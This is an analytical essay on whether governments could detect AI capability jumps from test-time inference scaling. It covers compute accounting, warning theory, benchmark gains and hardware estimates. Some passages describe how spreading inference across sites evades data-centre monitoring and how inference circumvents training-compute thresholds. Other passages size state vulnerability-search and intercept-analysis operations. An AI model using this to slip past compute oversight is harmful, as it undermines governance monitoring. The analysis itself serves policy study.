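# Whether a build-up of inference compute reveals capability jumps from test-time scaling

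## What is test-time scaling, and what would warning of it mean?

Test-time scaling means getting better results from a trained AI model by spending more computation on each task while the model runs. For years, developers improved large language models mainly by training bigger ones. A big training run is conspicuous because it uses a great many chips, usually in one place, for a single job. Extra computation at run time may not stand out, because it can take place in ordinary data centres, on the same chips used to serve paying customers. Whether an intelligence service could still notice it in time depends partly on how these models run and partly on what analysts mean by warning.

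### Training, inference and the cost of a token

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training is the computation that sets the weights, and inference is running the trained model to produce output, which leaves the weights unchanged. In both, the model processes text as tokens, which are often parts of words, and engineers count the computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

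Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an estimate of the world's inference capacity, explains that each weight used to process a token contributes one multiplication and one addition. Processing a token therefore takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. Active parameters are the weights used for that token, which in many large models are only a fraction of the total. Attention, the mechanism that relates each new token to the earlier ones, takes additional compute, which grows with the length of the text so far.

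A hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a direct answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP. If the operator lets the model produce a million tokens of working before the answer, the total rises to 2 × 10^17 FLOP, a thousand times as much (rather more if the working is a single unbroken text, because of attention). The weights are identical in both cases, so a rule that counts only training compute would count both as the same model.

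The multiplier can also change from one question to the next. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of an operator who uses 1,000 times the normal amount of compute on a deep mathematics problem and the normal amount on everything else. An operator can't do this by switching to a bigger model, because it uses more compute on every question.

How much test-time scaling adds to total compute use depends on how many questions it is applied to. For a model of the class of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship in 2023, Forethought uses round figures of 10^12 parameters, 10^13 training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. If a token takes the same compute in training and in use, which is a rough assumption, answering overtakes training in total compute after 10 billion answers. At that scale, a single question could use trillions of tokens before it appreciably changed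 the total, but doubling the tokens for every question could change it considerably. For an outside observer, the factor by which tokens per task increase therefore matters less than that factor multiplied by the number of tasks.

### Three ways to spend more

Operators can use the extra tokens for longer reasoning, many parallel attempts, or agents that work for hours. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) measures this compute in tokens generated or reasoning paths explored. It adds that gains are not guaranteed, because they depend on the task and on the method of searching and checking.

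Longer reasoning is the most familiar form. The model writes out intermediate steps, often totalling many thousands of tokens, before it gives a final answer, and each step builds on the text of the earlier ones. OpenAI brought the idea to wide notice in September 2024 with its o1 model. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, reported that o1's performance rose both with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and scoring) and with more time spent "thinking" about the question.

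In parallel sampling, the operator runs the same question many times, gets different answers by chance, and picks one, either by taking the most common answer or by having a separate program, a verifier, score them. A model that solves a problem in 1 attempt out of 100 needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one right answer, and a model that succeeds once in 1,000 needs 693. Sampling therefore soon runs through the easy problems, after which each further problem solved often requires exponentially more compute, as *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out. Someone or something must also recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, use "verification gap" for the shortfall when the correct answer is among the attempts but the system returns a different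 one.

Commercial products already combine these methods. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* describes a mode that generates many ideas at once, revises or combines them, and runs for longer before answering. In Aletheia, a mathematics system that Google DeepMind (2026) built on Deep Think, a generator proposes a solution and a verifier checks it. A reviser then corrects small faults, but the process restarts if the solution is badly flawed.

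An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It might write a program, run it, read the error message, try a different approach, and start other copies of the model on parts of the job, continuing for hours or days. Nobody outside the loop fixes the amount of computation in advance, although the operator can set a ceiling. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) tracked four such systems on fourteen open-ended problems from 100,000 tokens up to 100 million, the same factor of 1,000 as in the example above, with the weights unchanged throughout. Results kept improving, but each further token added less. The 100 million tokens include earlier text that the system stores and reuses at each step, and reused text does not require the full 2 FLOP per parameter again. An analyst therefore cannot convert a token count into FLOP without knowing what kinds of tokens it includes.

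Agents also have trouble knowing when they are right. Liu and colleagues chose tasks with an automatic scorer and recorded the best result so far, which cannot fall. Li and colleagues gave their agents no scorer and forced them to keep working. Accuracy often levelled off or dropped, partly because agents lost correct answers they had reached earlier. The same compute is more useful to an operator who can easily check the output.

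### How data centres serve a model

Serving a request has two phases. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once and store intermediate results in memory, in the KV cache. In decode, they produce the answer one token at a time, reading from that cache at each step. Prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy, but during decode they are mostly idle because the chips have to fetch the weights from memory again for every new token.

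Batching reduces this problem by using the weights for many requests each time the chips fetch them. Epoch AI calculates the effect for Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with about a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes, and one pass over them takes the rack about 0.87 milliseconds, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes at least 0.87 seconds even if the rack has only one user. With about 870 users at once, each with a prompt of 8,000 tokens, the rack produces 870 answers in about 1.3 seconds. These figures are idealised and real racks do worse, but the proportions explain why operators want full batches. Once the batch is full, arithmetic limits the speed, and more users only slow each other down. Longer prompts fill the batch with fewer users, about 130 when each prompt is 25,000 tokens.

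These requests are independent of one another, which matters to anyone watching for a build-up. A model of this size needs a group of chips close together to hold and run it, but a second group in another city or country can handle half the requests. Parallel attempts at one problem can also be split between sites, because the sites only need to exchange ordinary text at the end, for the selection. A single chain of reasoning is harder to divide, since each token depends on the one before.

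A conventional training run is much harder to spread across distant sites than inference. Thousands of chips each process a share of the data, then combine their corrections to the weights before each new step. Slow links would leave most of the chips idle, so developers connect them with very fast networks, typically at one site. Forethought concludes that spreading inference over many places avoids the need for a huge supply of electricity at any one of them, and will make it harder for governments to follow frontier AI by tracking the largest data centres.

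### What analysts mean by warning

The vocabulary of strategic warning was developed mainly to deal with surprise attack, and much of it comes from Cynthia Grabo, a US intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980. In *Anticipating Surprise*, Grabo (2002) distinguishes an indicator from an indication. An indicator is a step that an adversary should or may take in preparation, which analysts list in advance as something to watch for. An indication is information that the step is happening. For AI, one indicator could be "a developer withdraws capacity from its customers for its own use", and a credible report that a named company had done so last month would be an indication.

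Grabo uses "strategic warning" for a judgement, weeks or months ahead, that some action is probable. Tactical warning comes when the attacking forces are already moving. Neither is ever certain. A warning is a hypothesis that may be "neither confirmed nor refuted until it is too late", and it achieves nothing unless it reaches a decision-maker who acts on it. About ten days before China's offensive in Korea in November 1950, the responsible US committee's judgement gave substantial warning of a major intervention, but nobody ordered the advance to halt. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) argues from Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War of 1973 that governments that plan on receiving an unmistakable signal may never get one.

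Lead time is the interval between the warning and the event. Evidence often becomes scarcer as the event approaches. In *Strategic Warning*, an article on timing, Grabo explains that the movements outsiders can see best, large deployments and supplies, come weeks or months before an attack, and that once they are complete the attacker can strike more or less at will. The last steps are orders and staff meetings, which hardly anyone outside can see.

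False alarms also do harm, partly by making later warnings less credible. Between November 1939 and May 1940, a well-placed German officer told the Dutch of nearly every date that Hitler set for attacking them. Hitler reportedly postponed the western offensive 29 times, and when the final, correct warning came, the Dutch did not alert their forces. False alarms also waste resources. The CIA's *Strategic Warning*, a paper on dealings between analysts and policymakers, notes that resources spent against a threat that never materialises are not available against one that does.

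Seeing a capability is also easier than knowing its use, as data centres show. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements, estimates that a facility with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts. An electricity company can see a load that large. But the survey cites an estimate by Pilz and Heim that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed that size, which is probably an undercount. The size of the load alone does not show that a site is an AI facility, let alone whether it is running a chatbot or a cyber operation.

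### Two explanations for one build-up

An analyst who finds that a rival's inference capacity has grown must distinguish between two possible explanations. The first is growth in serving load, the inference used to answer customers, whether or not they pay. This load can grow because there are more customers or because they have moved to products that use more tokens. The second is strategic use, which is inference that a state or a developer runs for its own ends, such as cyber operations, intelligence analysis or AI research.

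In the military cases the build-up itself was strong evidence of purpose, because states do not ordinarily assemble large forces at great expense without expecting to use them. Grabo thought an extraordinary build-up was often the most important single indication of intent. That reasoning applies poorly to inference data centres, which can sell tokens from the day they open, while an armoured division earns nothing as it waits. Commercial demand alone would produce rapid construction. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's inference capacity was growing by a factor of 3.4 a year and token demand, on admittedly rough proxies, by a factor of about 10. A sign is evidence of strategic use only if it is more likely under strategic use than under ordinary growth in serving load, and more chips and more power are highly likely under both.

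Both hypotheses can also be true of the same building. An operator may serve customers on most of its racks and run its own projects on the rest, so the analyst is estimating the share used for those projects, which could be small. Strategic use also does not by itself amount to a capability jump, meaning a rise in what a state or company can do with AI that is large enough to change a rival's strategic assessment. A developer can use many tokens on a problem and still not solve it.

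A build-up of inference compute therefore gives useful warning of a capability jump only if the extra inference leaves a trace that ordinary serving load would be less likely to produce, and if that trace appears early enough for a government to act on it. Evidence may meet one condition but not the other. Construction is slow and hard to hide, so it gives plenty of lead time, but it offers little evidence of what the compute is for. Raising the number of tokens per task requires no construction if the chips are already running, and any trace of that change may appear only once the strategic use has begun.

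## How much capability can extra inference buy from a finished model?

The first question is whether extra inference can produce a capability jump. Some researchers compare models that had different amounts of training, to see how much extra inference the less-trained model needs to match the other. Others test one model with several inference budgets. The comparisons between models came first, and debates about regulation rely on their estimates of how much inference can substitute for training.

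### The exchange rate between training and inference

If a small model with a large inference budget gets the same score as a bigger model with a small one, the small model's developer has used extra inference compute in place of training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated how much of one can replace a given amount of the other. They looked at several techniques, including search in a board game and repeated sampling of computer programs, and gave their estimates in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

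For most language tasks, they expected 1 to 2 orders of magnitude more compute per answer to replace about 1 order of magnitude of training compute. For tasks that break down into steps, they expected 2 to 3 orders of magnitude to replace about 2, which is roughly the gap in training compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Their largest estimate was for tasks where a computer can easily check answers and failed attempts do little harm. There, 5 to 6 orders of magnitude more inference compute might replace 3 to 4 of training compute.

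Much of the evidence for that last estimate came from AlphaCode, a program-writing system from 2022. Its success rate was still climbing at the largest number of samples if it could submit every program it wrote. If it had to choose ten, extra samples eventually stopped helping, and the largest possible trade was 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute for 1 order of magnitude less training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson had low confidence in the larger figure because they got it by extending a fitted curve over twice the range of their data, and because the gains on an easier set of maths problems stopped even with unlimited submissions.

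Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, restates the general rate in terms of added inference. Ten times the inference compute is equivalent to 3 to 10 times the compute for pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of training), and gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. Where they level off matters a great deal for regulation. *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 paper on AI governance, warns that a developer could keep a training run below a legal threshold and still reach frontier capabilities by using more inference. If the gains never levelled off, any finished model could in principle reach those capabilities with enough inference.

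### Checking the rate against public test results

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) looked for that levelling-off in public data. He did the work on a fellowship at MIRI, a research institute that has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, so he had a practical reason to ask whether such a limit would hold.

He took test results published by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates models, and matched them to Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The tests were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many disciplines) and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each test he sorted the results into eight bands by the number of tokens the model generated, then averaged the ten best scores in each band.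 He repeated this for models grouped by training compute and by release date.

In every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores rose as models used more tokens and then flattened. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. Newer models also scored higher with the same number of tokens and could usually make use of more, but the gain per extra token showed no steady trend. He concludes that training compute thresholds still work, although whoever sets them should allow for some gain from inference. He thinks the data weaken the fear that inference could make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP perform like one trained with 10^27.

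Some of the flattening would happen anyway, because a test score can't go above 100%. Villalobos and Atkinson saw something similar in the board game Hex, where the trade between training and search disappeared as the program approached perfect play. A flat curve may therefore mean the test has no harder questions left.

Ruiloba Portilla's summary puts the exchange rate at roughly 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for 1 of training, which is higher than his data support. He derives the rate from a single point, a score of 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models in the higher training band reached that score with 111,300 tokens. Models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million, which is 14.4 times as many, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. A rate of 1.4 would require about 2.8 million tokens.

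Those figures also count tokens, and a smaller model uses less compute per token. Villalobos and Atkinson give a rule of thumb that the compute for a single inference is roughly the square root of the training compute. A model with a tenth of the training compute would then use about 3.2 times less compute per token, so 14.4 times the tokens would take only 4.5 times the compute, an increase of about 0.7 orders of magnitude. Developers don't always follow that rule. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models used nine times the training compute of the smaller one but has only 1.4 times the active parameters. With that ratio, 14.4 times the tokens would take about ten times the compute, or 1 order of magnitude more. In both cases, replacing training with inference takes less compute than the published rate suggests, which slightly weakens the case for training thresholds.

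I would be wrong, however, to treat 0.7 or 1.0 as a new constant.

The bands contain different models from different dates, the training compute of most closed models is an estimate, and the calculation depends on one score in one test.

The gpt-oss pair allows a closer comparison, because OpenAI released both models on the same day and each has settings for low and high reasoning effort, which change the number of tokens but not the weights. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored higher at every budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained 5.15 times as much as gpt-oss-20b from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, a test of agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more. Each slope is based on only two points, so a small error in one score could change these ratios a lot. Still, the larger model tended to gain more on the harder tests, which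 suggests that inference is a poor substitute for training on the hardest tasks. Ruiloba Portilla did not cover repeated sampling with a checker, the method for which Villalobos and Atkinson found the best rate.

### One model, several budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models from May 2025 to March 2026. They kept each model fixed and varied its inference budget. Each model made ten attempts at every task, five with feedback on whether each submission was right and five without. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget went from the usual limit to a much higher one.

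| Test | Field | Usual limit (tokens) | Extended limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
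| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics result is uncertain because it rests on only 12 FrontierMath problems. The gain of 11.7 points equals about one and a half problems, and the margin of plus or minus 11 points is nearly as large as the gain. The software gains were small because the usual token limits were already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of this research, reports a rise of about 25% on the two software tests when the budget goes from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, scores hardly changed even though the budget grew more than 600-fold.

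These figures are also somewhat generous, because McFadyen and colleagues count a task as solved if any submission was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most tests.

In cyber security the gains continue for longer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. These runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. But a constant gain per doubling still means diminishing returns per token. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a 20-fold increase, and getting the same gain again would require a billion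 tokens.

AISI also reports the results as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14.

Part of that increase comes from no longer stopping the model before it finishes. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this effect from using more compute on the same task. A person also needs more hours for a longer job, and the extra hours don't make that person cleverer. The distinction may matter less to a rival government, because if its analysts had based their estimate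 on the 2-hour figure, the 14-hour figure would surprise them whatever the reason for it.

### Budget, model or harness?

A better result can come from more tokens, new weights, or the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its work. Both tokens and weights affected results on "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens, but a larger budget wasn't enough by itself. With up to 100 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, averaged 22 and, AISI reported, finished the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts.

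A later version of Mythos Preview then finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between 3 and 6 could be chance, but the later version also completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", that no model had solved before. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can bring notable jumps without a new release. An outsider could easily mistake such an update for a gain from extra inference, because the product's name stays the same.

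The effect of the harness, the software around the model, is harder to isolate. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, often a few hundred thousand tokens, so it can't use 50 million tokens unless the harness summarises its earlier work as it goes. AISI says it can't measure exactly how much of the gain comes from the harness and how much from the model. Its comparison shows that newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones with the same type of harness. A model's fixed weights therefore limit how much it can gain from extra inference, and a bigger budget helps most when the model is already good at long tasks.

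### Sixty-eight open problems in mathematics

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes the hardest recent test, a set of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. It gets one attempt at each conjecture and must stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours.

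A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, one for $218 and the other for $247. Four other models solved none with the same limits and harness. That difference comes from the model, although two solutions are little to base a comparison on.

Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total, it solved 5 of the 68 problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cautions that the agent's setup also varied and that some problems got more attempts than others, so the result may not be due to the larger budgets alone.

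An accident in the main run gives a better comparison. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the harness charged for tokens at the rates of an older model, which were about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 actually ran to between $545 and $572. In that run GPT-6 Astra also disproved a third conjecture, at a cost of $405, and the official score leaves it out. With the same weights and the same harness, then, it solved two problems for up to $300 each and three for up to about $550 each. (The model saw the wrong balance as it worked, which may have affected how it paced itself.)

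The pricing error also affects the comparison of total costs. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that the main run cost roughly $20,000. But 65 unsuccessful attempts at $545 or more each cost over $35,000 in total, so the full effort cost about 6 times as much as the main run, not 11 times.

Repeated attempts helped with some conjectures and not with others. GPT-6 Astra solved one conjecture in all 6 attempts and another in all 4. It solved two more in only 1 of 3 attempts each, and for those a second or third try was clearly worth the money. It made 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures and solved none of them. If the attempts were independent and its average chance of success had been above about 1.7% per attempt, it would have had at least a 95% chance of solving one or more. More attempts might still solve some of them, but probably at a much higher price per solution.

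By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Without knowing how much compute OpenAI used, an outsider can't tell how much of that progress came from a better model and how much from a larger compute budget.

### Why it helps to be able to check the answer

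Extra attempts are useful only if someone can pick out the right one. Suppose a model finds the right answer once in 1,000 attempts, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts, the checker will accept about 1 right answer and 10 wrong ones. An accepted answer is right only about 9% of the time, and this stays true after a million attempts. A checker that almost never accepts a wrong answer, such as the proof checker Lean, removes this limit, so the operator can keep sampling until an answer passes.

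Checking also helps during the work, while an agent can still correct its mistakes. McFadyen and colleagues measured the value of such feedback by telling models whether each submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The smaller gain is the better guide to practical use, because nobody has an answer key for an unsolved question. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the feedback did not significantly change the models' eventual success, perhaps because they could already learn a good deal by running code.

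Villalobos and Atkinson's most favourable rate also applies only where little is lost when an attempt fails. They named hacking and chip design as important fields that might qualify. Hacking qualifies only in part, because although an attacker can search a private copy of some software for weaknesses as often as it likes and lose only compute, a failed attempt on a live network may alert the defenders. Simulated attacks may therefore overstate what a large budget would achieve in a real operation.

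### How large a jump is plausible?

For general knowledge and reasoning, a hundredfold increase in inference might improve a model as much as training it with 10 to 100 times the compute, if the gains don't level off first. The top of that range would equal the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Direct tests suggest a smaller gain. On Humanity's Last Exam, an inference budget 78 times larger added 8.3 points when the model got no feedback. Gains of that size would be welcome to a developer but would hardly change a rival's strategic assessment.

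Cyber operations are the strongest candidate for a real jump, followed by software and formal mathematics. AISI earlier estimated, from tests at 2.5 million tokens, that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. A budget 20 times larger raised the horizon from 2 hours to 14, which is nearly three doublings, or about 13 months of progress at that rate. In mathematics, larger budgets have turned a few failures into successes but left most of the hard problems unsolved.

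None of these tests covers intelligence analysis or military planning, where feedback may come late or never. AISI expects smaller gains in such conditions. The flat results in medicine are consistent with that, but they come from a single test. The tests also used far less compute than a state could afford. AISI mentions one software project on which a model used up to a billion tokens and was still making progress that earlier models could not. Nobody has publicly shown how a frontier model performs with a thousand times that amount.

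Any advantage from a large budget is likely to be temporary. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, points out that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of a given score on a broad set of tests falls by a factor of 73 a year, or 27 by another method that excludes an outlier. His estimates vary widely, but at those two rates, a result that needs 100 times the normal budget today would need only the normal budget in 13 to 17 months. A government that pays for the extra inference now would get the capability about a year before its rivals could buy it at ordinary prices.

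## How much hardware does a strategically important use of inference need?

In the cyber and mathematics tests, a single attempt cost tens or hundreds of dollars. A state seeking a strategic advantage would pay for thousands of attempts or run thousands of agents at once. The more chips this takes, the more hardware there is for an outsider to find, and published figures are good enough to estimate the number roughly.

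### From agents to megawatts

The calculation starts with the rate at which the whole operation writes tokens. For agents that run all the time, this is the number of agents multiplied by the speed of each. For a job with a deadline, it is the number of tasks multiplied by the tokens per task, divided by the seconds available. The number of chips then follows:

chips = output tokens per second ÷ output tokens per second per chip

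Multiplying the number of chips by the power each one needs gives the total power in megawatts, and dividing the number of chips by the size of a country's fleet gives the share of the fleet needed.

The hardest number to find is the throughput of one chip, meaning its total output for all users. Epoch AI modelled the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at the end of 2025, 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, as if all of them served Kimi K2.6, a mixture-of-experts model with only 32 billion weights active for each token. It corrected its theoretical figures against 111 test runs of a near-identical model on real chips. Together the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With 25,000 tokens of input the total fell to 6 billion, and with 128,000 it fell to 500 million. Dividing by 3.4 million chips gives about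 5,900, 1,800 and 150 tokens a second per chip.

A separate measurement supports the lowest of these. Wccftech's *Here's How NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Is Dominating Long Context DeepSeek Workloads* reports that LMSYS engineers running a DeepSeek model on long inputs reached a peak of 226 tokens a second per GB300, about 1.5 times what they got from a GB200.

For power and fleet size, the usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which counts every chip by its peak speed relative to Nvidia's older H100. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The Blackwells made up about 40% of the total, so each counts as about 2.4 H100s. OpenAI had data centres with a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts and, by the same estimate, 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is 1.1 kilowatts for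 each H100-equivalent, or about 2.6 for a Blackwell. (Epoch AI worked out the number of chips from the power, so this ratio mostly reflects its own assumptions about the hardware.)

Capacity also exceeds the power that chips draw in practice. Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal (2026), in *From Servers to Sites*, describe chips that run at 80–90% of their rated power when processing a prompt (prefill) and at 40–60% when generating output (decode). An operation that mostly generates output would therefore use noticeably less electricity than the capacity figure suggests. To estimate power for the whole site, they add the power of the other computing equipment to that of the servers and multiply by a factor for cooling and electrical losses.

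The yardstick for a country here is a fleet of 1 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic alone had at least that many at the end of 2025, so a given use of inference would take up a much smaller share of the United States' fleet.

### Thirty thousand research agents

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed how many agents work on its own research and engineering. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 were running at any given time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic did not say how fast they write, but at an assumed 50 tokens a second each, they would write 1.5 million tokens a second, or about 130 billion a day. In a reasonable middle case, a chip produces 1,000 to 5,000 tokens a second, so the agents would need 300 to 1,500 chips, which fill between four and 21 racks.

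The table shows how the answer changes with the amount of text the agents read.

| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Chips for 1.5 million tokens a second | Power capacity | Share of a fleet of 1 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 255 | 0.7 MW | 0.06% |
| 25,000 tokens | 850 | 2.2 MW | 0.2% |
| 128,000 tokens | 10,200 | 27 MW | 2.4% |

The output is the same in every row. From the first row to the last, the input grows 16-fold but the number of chips grows 40-fold, partly because of attention.

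The estimate in the last row is too high for most agents. Epoch AI treated every request as new, but an agent that has already read 128,000 tokens can keep the results in the KV cache and process only what has changed. Its cache is about 4.2 gigabytes, and at 50 tokens a second the chips have 20 milliseconds to read it for each token. Epoch AI found that delays take up about 5 of those milliseconds and that real racks reach about 30% of their rated memory speed. At that speed, a rack can read 2.6 terabytes in the remaining 15 milliseconds, enough for the model's weights and the caches of about 500 agents. Thirty thousand agents would then need 60 racks, or about 4,300 chips. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, would further reduce the number of chips.

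The assumed rate of fifty tokens a second may be too high. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August. If that was all of them, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds and, at the assumed rate, wrote about 4,000 tokens per decision. That seems like a lot, especially since agents often have to wait for a program or an experiment to finish. If the billion was only a sample, the agents made decisions more often, and the assumed rate is more plausible.

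Market prices imply a much larger footprint. Epoch AI calculates that $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, including the cost of reading 25 tokens for each one written. At that price, 130 billion tokens a day cost $7.8 million. OpenAI's spending can be used to estimate how many chips that would rent. Epoch AI cites press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, a year in which its fleet grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If the growth rate was constant, the fleet averaged about 900,000, and OpenAI paid about $2 per H100-equivalent per hour. At that rate, $7.8 million a day would rent 162,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI guesses that about half the price of OpenAI's models is gross margin, and if the same is true of Anthropic, the number falls to 81,000.

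The throughput figures gave only 2,000 H100-equivalents for the same mix of input and output. Claude Opus is probably a bigger model than Kimi K2.6, which would explain part of the gap but not all of it. At Kimi K2.6's prices, which Epoch AI guesses are close to cost, the money charged for the tokens would still pay for 32,000 H100-equivalents, 16 times as many as the throughput figures imply. Commercial providers have to keep spare chips for busy hours, and many probably run less efficiently than Epoch AI's model, so the throughput estimate is best read as a lower bound.

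Even 81,000 H100-equivalents would fit on one site. Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI built in Memphis, has about 300,000.

### Mathematics, software flaws and intercepted text

The search for proofs of Erdős's conjectures, which cost more than $220,000, was small by these standards. At $2 an hour, $220,000 would rent 110,000 H100-equivalent hours, which is 150 chips for a month or 1,000 for four and a half days. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, or at most $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour if all of the money were for Colossus 1. At that rate, $220,000 would rent only about 39,000 hours. Part of the money also presumably went to OpenAI's margin rather than to chips, since it paid for tokens at list prices.

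Searching for software vulnerabilities takes more hardware because there is so much software to search. Suppose an agency picks 10,000 programs and makes ten attempts on each in a month, using up to 50 million tokens per attempt. At $60 an attempt, the maximum in AISI's cyber tests, the search would cost $6 million. That would rent about 4,200 H100-equivalents for the month, which need about 5 megawatts of power capacity. At the tests' average of about $10 an attempt, the agency would need 700 H100-equivalents. The length of each attempt matters more here than the number of attempts. If every attempt used a billion tokens at the same price per token, the agency would need 83,000 H100-equivalents, so it would probably save runs of that length for the most valuable targets.

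Reading intercepted text takes little hardware. At the shortest input length, where each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, a Blackwell chip that writes 5,900 tokens a second handles almost six requests a second and reads about 47,000 tokens a second. An agency that collected 100 million documents a day, each 8,000 tokens long, and wanted a 1,000-token report on every one would need about 200 chips, or 460 H100-equivalents. If the true throughput were 16 times lower, as the comparison with Kimi's prices suggests, it would need about 7,400 H100-equivalents. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per image, eight images would use as many input tokens as one of these documents.

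All three fit inside an ordinary data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents, a size that hundreds of sites exceed.

### Automated AI research

Automated research is the hardest of the four to estimate, because agents that do research also run experiments. The 30,000 agents at Anthropic write code that trains or tests other models, usually on separate chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, and that compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease. A state that copied only the agents would have plenty of ideas and code but little hardware to test them on. The hardware that runs the agents is therefore a minimum for the research programme as a whole.

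OpenAI's own use of agents suggests a similar scale. In mid-August, its median researcher by agent use consumed more than $600 of inference a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile consumed more than $7,000. A laboratory of 1,000 people who all used agents as heavily as the researcher at the 90th percentile would consume about $7 million of inference a day, close to the $7.8 million for Anthropic's 30,000 agents.

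This modest amount of hardware could bring a large return. IFP, an American policy institute, considers a scenario in which automated research produces jumps like the one in Claude Mythos's cyber skills as often as every week or every day, though it stresses that the evidence is thin. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found that the company now develops its systems about twice as fast as it did a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that AI was speeding up the research but that it was hard to say by how much. So nobody can yet attribute the doubling to the agents, and it is even less clear what a rival would gain from running 30,000 of its own.

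### Uses that need part of a national fleet

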